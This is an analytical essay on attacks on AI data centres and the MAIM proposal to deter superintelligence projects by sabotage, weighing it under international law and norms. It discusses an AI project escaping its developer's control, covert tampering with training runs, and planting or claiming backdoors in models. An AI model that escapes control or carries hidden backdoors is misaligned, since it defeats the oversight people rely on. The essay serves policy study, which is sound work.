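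The attacks also hit AI computing, as Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) emphasizes. The data centers they struck housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on American Nvidia chips that Russia can't easily replace. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the attacks to set back Russian AI but to have little effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already years behind.

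Ukraine described its strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on its data centers and telecommunications sites. Retaliation by itself doesn't make a civilian building a lawful target. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines both governments' justifications under the law of armed conflict.

Under that law, a data center is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A center can meet this test if it is training or updating military AI, but not merely because it trained a model before the war. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective once part of it qualifies. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must also weigh the harm to the civilian parts. On its view, an attacker might have to choose a digital operation over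 a drone strike if that would achieve the same result with less civilian damage.

The norm could apply to a digital attack of this kind, but its legal condition would often exempt the attacker. In 2024 hackers associated with Ukraine's security service claimed to have wrecked a data center used by Russian military, energy and telecommunications operators. If the center was helping Russia's armed forces, Ukraine could argue that the attack was a lawful act of war and so did not breach the norm.

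Armed forces and civilians often rent computing power from the same few companies. As a data center takes on more customers, the case for calling it critical infrastructure gets stronger, but it also becomes more likely that some of its work is military. UNIDIR suggested in April that states use the new UN forum, the Global Mechanism, to discuss how to protect facilities that serve both.

No government appears to have cited the infrastructure norm over any of the 2026 strikes. The closest precedent is Iran's complaint in June 2025 about alleged Israeli attacks on Iranian data centers, which came less than nine months before Iran struck Amazon data centers.

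## The proposal to deter superintelligence projects by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argued that states will sabotage a rival that comes close to building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They proposed turning this threat into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the AI data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

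MAIM works only if data centers stay vulnerable, so it conflicts with any norm meant to protect them. But a carelessly worded norm could help MAIM's supporters by making some attacks on data centers look legitimate.

### Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

The paper focuses on the danger of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. A country that started one a few months before its rivals might end up far ahead of them. It could then develop weapons they couldn't match, perhaps including a missile defense that made their nuclear weapons useless. It might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. Other states would therefore feel threatened whether the project succeeded or failed.

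Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, that promises of restraint would not reassure rival states. Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence was only for peaceful use.

Critics doubt that one country would get so far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that AI capabilities may never improve suddenly, that China could steal a finished American model, and that nuclear powers could probably protect their arsenals. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps and to reach some fields much later than others. A discovery in biology, for instance, still needs years of testing.

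These are good reasons to doubt the forecast, but a government may attack out of fear even if that fear is mistaken. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about which is ahead. Mazarr agrees that perceptions matter, but he saw little sign that American or Chinese leaders expected a sudden strategic defeat.

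### The steps from spying to war

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the rival's project to learn what it is building and where.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly tamper with the training process, so that the finished model disappoints. The paper compares this to Stuxnet.
3. Hackers openly attack a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
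4. Armed forces attack the data center itself, which the paper considers probably unnecessary.
5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

For secret tampering, fast16 is a closer precedent than Stuxnet because it corrupted only results.

The paper also proposes measures to keep these threats from causing a war by mistake. Governments would tell one another which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would improve their cyberweapons so that they relied less on missiles, and build large data centers far from cities. Inspectors, eventually with help from AI, would check how the centers were being used. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state should avoid protecting its AI projects so heavily that a rival sees this as a drastic escalation.

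The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack. Under MAIM, a state instead attacks first, before the rival can finish its project.

### Where MAIM collides with a protective norm

Under existing UN norms, each state should protect its own critical infrastructure. A government that classified its AI data centers as critical infrastructure would have strong reason to make them as secure as possible, while MAIM requires it to leave them exposed. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to see what the companies are doing and be able to stop it without missiles.

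The right level of security would be hard to find. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says it would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for foreign governments to get in.

Some of the proposed attacks conflict with the current infrastructure norm. Secretly degrading a training run might not breach it, but disabling a power plant that also supplies a town very likely would. Such an attack could cut off the town's electricity without stopping the AI project, because the data center might have backup power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026) cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their connection to the grid.

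MAIM would also encourage pre-positioning, since a state needs access beforehand to sabotage a project at short notice. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that all this conflicts with current expectations. They think norms should become warier of building superintelligence and "more accepting of efforts to disrupt it".

The original paper proposes inspections to help states tell dangerous AI projects from acceptable ones, so that they do not attack data centers that only run consumer services. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that the United States or China would make this distinction both accurately and in time.

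A recursion, in which AI models do the AI research, would also be technically difficult to detect, because those models would run much like the copies of a chatbot that answer the public's questions. The same chips could serve customers by day and do AI research at night. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips were computing, not just what the building was for.

### Red lines that are hard to draw and hard to see

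Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, thinks that line comes too late. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, he warns that a project that crossed it might be very close to a decisive advantage. Developers could also approach the line so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack. Some of this automation has already happened. AI coding agents play what Rendall and colleagues call a crucial role in AI engineering.

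Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which leaves time to react. They also argue that a red line can be vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the US grid.

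That comparison only partly works. A blackout is obvious to everyone, so the uncertainty is about how the United States would respond. With automated research, the two sides might also disagree about whether anyone had crossed the line.

Abecassis would move the red lines to things that are easier to monitor, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. He acknowledges that this would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

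Even a clear line is of little use if states can't tell when a rival has crossed it. Arnold, a political scientist, writes that American spies might mistake China's stockpiling of chips for an ordinary cloud computing program for a race to superintelligence, or might miss a breakthrough that came from better algorithms, which don't show up in a count of chips or buildings. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors.

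Closer spying carries its own risks, because the access needed to watch a project can also be used to steal from it. Each side might also spread false information to make its projects look less advanced.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but blame the danger on the race to build superintelligence. Without MAIM, they say, frightened states would act on the same poor information and have no agreed way to communicate. They expect the threat of sabotage to push governments toward inspections.

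Abecassis finds this circular. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening to punish a rival that crosses a red line, but without inspections it can't see whether the rival has crossed it, so the threat isn't credible. The state could threaten other targets to gain access, but it would then be using a wider conflict to prevent a narrower one. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the danger would exist without MAIM, but they are less able to explain how a government would get the first reliable inspections.

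### Sabotage that may not work twice

According to MIRI's essay, sabotage would probably delay a project but not stop it, since developers can go back to an earlier saved copy of a model. The essay estimates that even Stuxnet affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are harder to attack together than centrifuges because they may be of different types, in different buildings, and controlled by different companies.

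Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises about a race for superintelligence. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued, but more slowly. He had not seen hacking, or even physical strikes, halt AI development. This is weak evidence because a game reflects its players' assumptions, but the outcome resembles what happened at Natanz, where Iran kept enriching uranium and improved its security.

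*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that a state cannot stop progress in algorithms and chip design by attacking large data centers. Developers may eventually not need such centers, as methods improve and they learn to spread training over many sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI development is unusually exposed at present because its huge data centers give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most AI companies have lax security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer would otherwise spend on research. A delay can also be valuable if governments use it to negotiate.

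Delaney suggests that even limited sabotage might also work by making the United States afraid to use a model for military purposes. China could plant a backdoor in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. A bluff would take little effort, and the developer might be unable to disprove it.

Delay is therefore a more realistic aim than prevention. Delay also gives the victim time to learn, and a saboteur who has exploited one weakness may have to find another for the next attack.

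### Escalation and the authors' later position

If developers respond to sabotage by making their projects much harder to hack, missile strikes may be the only threat left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider that situation dangerously unstable. A government might strike the wrong data center because its rival had started hiding its most advanced work.

Mazarr, an analyst at the American research organization RAND, thinks neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that MAIM contradicts the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither had much to gain from striking first. MAIM would keep both sides constantly ready to strike first if the other crossed a threshold that neither could define well.

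Wildeford and Delaney also object that the victim of sabotage can make threats of its own. They read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American superintelligence was a smaller risk than nuclear retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that escalating gradually gives both sides time to back down, and that early attacks can show a rival it has crossed a line. But the first step is sabotage meant to look like bad luck, and a developer that blames its own software for a disappointing model has not been warned. For the sabotage to work as a message, the attacker has to reveal it, at least privately, and then loses much of the protection of secrecy.

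Their reply also describes MAIM more modestly than its name suggests. They call the comparison with nuclear deterrence pedagogical and hope that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a verifiable system. They say it would be useful even if it failed to prevent superintelligence, because it would slow a rival down and reveal the rival's intentions. This more modest version is easier to defend but less reassuring to a government asked to leave its data centers open to attack.

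Delaney later reviewed the whole debate and put numbers on it. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, there is a 60 percent chance that it will carry out attacks severe enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

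He therefore estimates about a one-in-four chance that MAIM will take hold. The inputs are personal judgments, but they show that someone can find MAIM plausible and still think it will probably not happen.

### Three ways a norm could legitimize sabotage

People may read a limited ban as permission for everything it doesn't cover. If states agreed not to attack data centers that serve the public, a saboteur could argue that they had deliberately left training centers out. Corn and Jensen already think that a carefully designed operation against training data might not break any rule, and the new norm would give their view some political support.

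Leaving a target out of the norm takes no protection away from it, because attacking it was no more forbidden before the norm existed. The drafters could also add a sentence saying that leaving a target out does not mean approving attacks on it, much as the UN experts did in 2021 for sectors missing from their list. Governments accused of attacks since 2015 have mostly denied involvement, and have rarely argued that their target fell outside the norm. The risk that the norm would imply permission therefore looks fairly small, and the added sentence would reduce it further.

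An agreed exception is more dangerous, because governments would openly approve some attacks. MIRI's essay cites a 2023 TIME article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI. He wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated the moratorium. Under such an agreement, armed forces could plan and rehearse these attacks as legitimate work. A government could also invoke the exception in bad faith, as Russia invoked self-defense when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

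Supporters of an exception can reply that states already sabotage one another. Hendrycks and Khoja think military hackers hardly need an excuse to prepare attacks on AI data centers, since preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is their job. A rule might at least confine these attacks to projects that break agreed limits and to methods that spare hospitals and banks. An attacker who relied on the exception would also have to admit the attack and justify it, which covert attackers avoid.

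This argument is strong if someone other than the attacker decides whether a project has broken the limits. Otherwise, the exception does little to limit attacks. Under MAIM as Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, a state attacks whenever it perceives a project as an imminent threat, so a government would have more freedom to attack the more fearful it was.

Sabotage could also become accepted because nobody punishes it. Delaney writes that cyberattacks are already normal between states, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. The silence over Stuxnet also suggests that states tolerate cyberattacks. If states agreed to a new norm and then immediately broke it without consequences, the norm might even do harm by showing that they had not meant what they agreed to.

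The best counterargument is the Nicaragua case's reasoning that a breach a state hides or denies does little to change the rule. Other governments also can't accept a practice they don't know about.

MAIM would weaken this safeguard. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, so a government that adopted MAIM would have to announce in advance that it felt entitled to sabotage certain projects. If other governments did not object, the announcement would do more to make sabotage acceptable than another secret operation like Stuxnet would. But an announced policy is also easier to oppose, because governments could object to it without first proving who carried out an attack.

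### Three possible wordings

The table compares three possible forms of a norm for AI data centers, assuming that each covers only digital attacks in peacetime.

| Wording | What it protects | What it permits by implication | What someone must verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full ban: states should not damage, disrupt or corrupt any AI data center or the models in it | All AI centers, including those that only train models | Spying, export controls and other pressure that stops short of sabotage | Whether sabotage took place, and who did it |
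| Public-service ban: states should not do this to AI data centers that serve the public | Centers that hospitals, banks and other users depend on | Sabotage of centers used only for training, research or military work | What each center does, and for whom |
| Conditional ban: states should not do this unless a project breaches agreed limits | Every project that stays within the limits | Sabotage of projects that exceed them | Whether a project exceeded the limits, and whether the attack went further than allowed |

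The full ban is the simplest to state. Mazarr has proposed something close to it: the United States and China would formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. He concedes that they trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so he would also disperse and harden AI facilities. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience rather than on slowing AI progress. Hardening complements a full ban because it still helps if a country breaks its promise.

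A full ban is weak because it would require a government to hold back even if it believed a rival was about to gain permanent dominance or lose control of its AI. The government could still protest, impose sanctions or restrict chip exports, but it would probably ignore the ban if it thought its survival was at stake.

The public-service ban is closest to the existing norm and might be the easiest to agree on. It would protect the people who depend on AI today. But it would give developers a reason to run a hospital's AI system in the same building as their most sensitive training runs, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want potential targets kept away from civilians. Because ordinary services and automated research can run on the same chips, an attacker and a victim could also honestly disagree about whether a data center was protected.

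The conditional ban responds most directly to the fear behind MAIM, but states would first need to agree on the limits. A limit on the number of chips in one place would be easier to check than a limit on what a model can do, though it would need to be revised regularly as algorithms improved. Hendrycks and Khoja mention methods for verifying where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers, and they describe the early research on such methods as promising.

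Enforcement is less developed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals likely to influence the major powers, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a baseline. The drafters could therefore lift the ban on sabotage only after states had tried sanctions. They would also have to choose who declares a breach. If the accused state has a veto, the exception may never apply to a great power, and if each state decides for itself, the ban may not restrain anyone.

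Barnett and Scher, also of MIRI, see a regime of threatened sabotage as at best a step toward an agreement with verification. They rate the risk of war as high under such a regime and low under the agreement. They have a stake in this comparison because they favor a halt to dangerous AI development. But their basic point, that a state has less reason to attack on suspicion if it can check on its rival, holds whatever limits states choose.

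### How an AI project differs from Natanz

Supporters of MAIM use Iran as a precedent. The original paper cites Stuxnet, and in September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to America's continuing efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program. The methods are comparable, but the legal situation is very different.

When Stuxnet attacked Iran's centrifuges, a binding Security Council demand required Iran to stop enriching uranium, so the attackers' sympathizers could say that Iran had no right to run them. The demand can't have been the original reason for the operation, because the malware was in development before the Council acted.

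Iran's legal position has changed twice since then. The 2015 nuclear deal ended the UN Security Council's demand that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, and allowed enrichment within limits. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran was exceeding those limits, but the demand was not in force. Britain, France and Germany then triggered a clause that restored the earlier resolutions at the end of September 2025, days after Hendrycks and Khoja published their comparison. Iran, Russia and China reject the restoration as invalid.

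No Security Council decision or treaty limits how capable an AI system a country may build. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training AI as normal and legitimate, and missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable. The Council is also unlikely to impose a limit on the United States or China, the two countries that matter most to MAIM, because each can veto a resolution. It could more easily restrict a smaller country, as it did Iran.

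One of the better legal defenses for sabotage is to call it a countermeasure against another state's violation of international law. Iran was alleged to have committed such violations, but a state that sabotages an AI project has none to cite unless the project breaks some rule, for example by relying on hacked foreign systems.

Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to speak of self-defense, saying that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". This claim goes well beyond what governments accept. Even the states that would act before an attack require it to be imminent, and a training run is further from an attack than a stockpile of finished weapons is. The claim would be stronger if the rival had announced that it would use the AI against a particular country as soon as training ended.

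The remaining defense is necessity, which does not require the other state to have broken a rule. It would fit best if a project seemed about to escape its developer's control. But under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the act must be the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Necessity can't excuse an illegal use of force. A state that helped create the danger can't plead it either, which would be a problem for any government that had been racing to build superintelligence itself.
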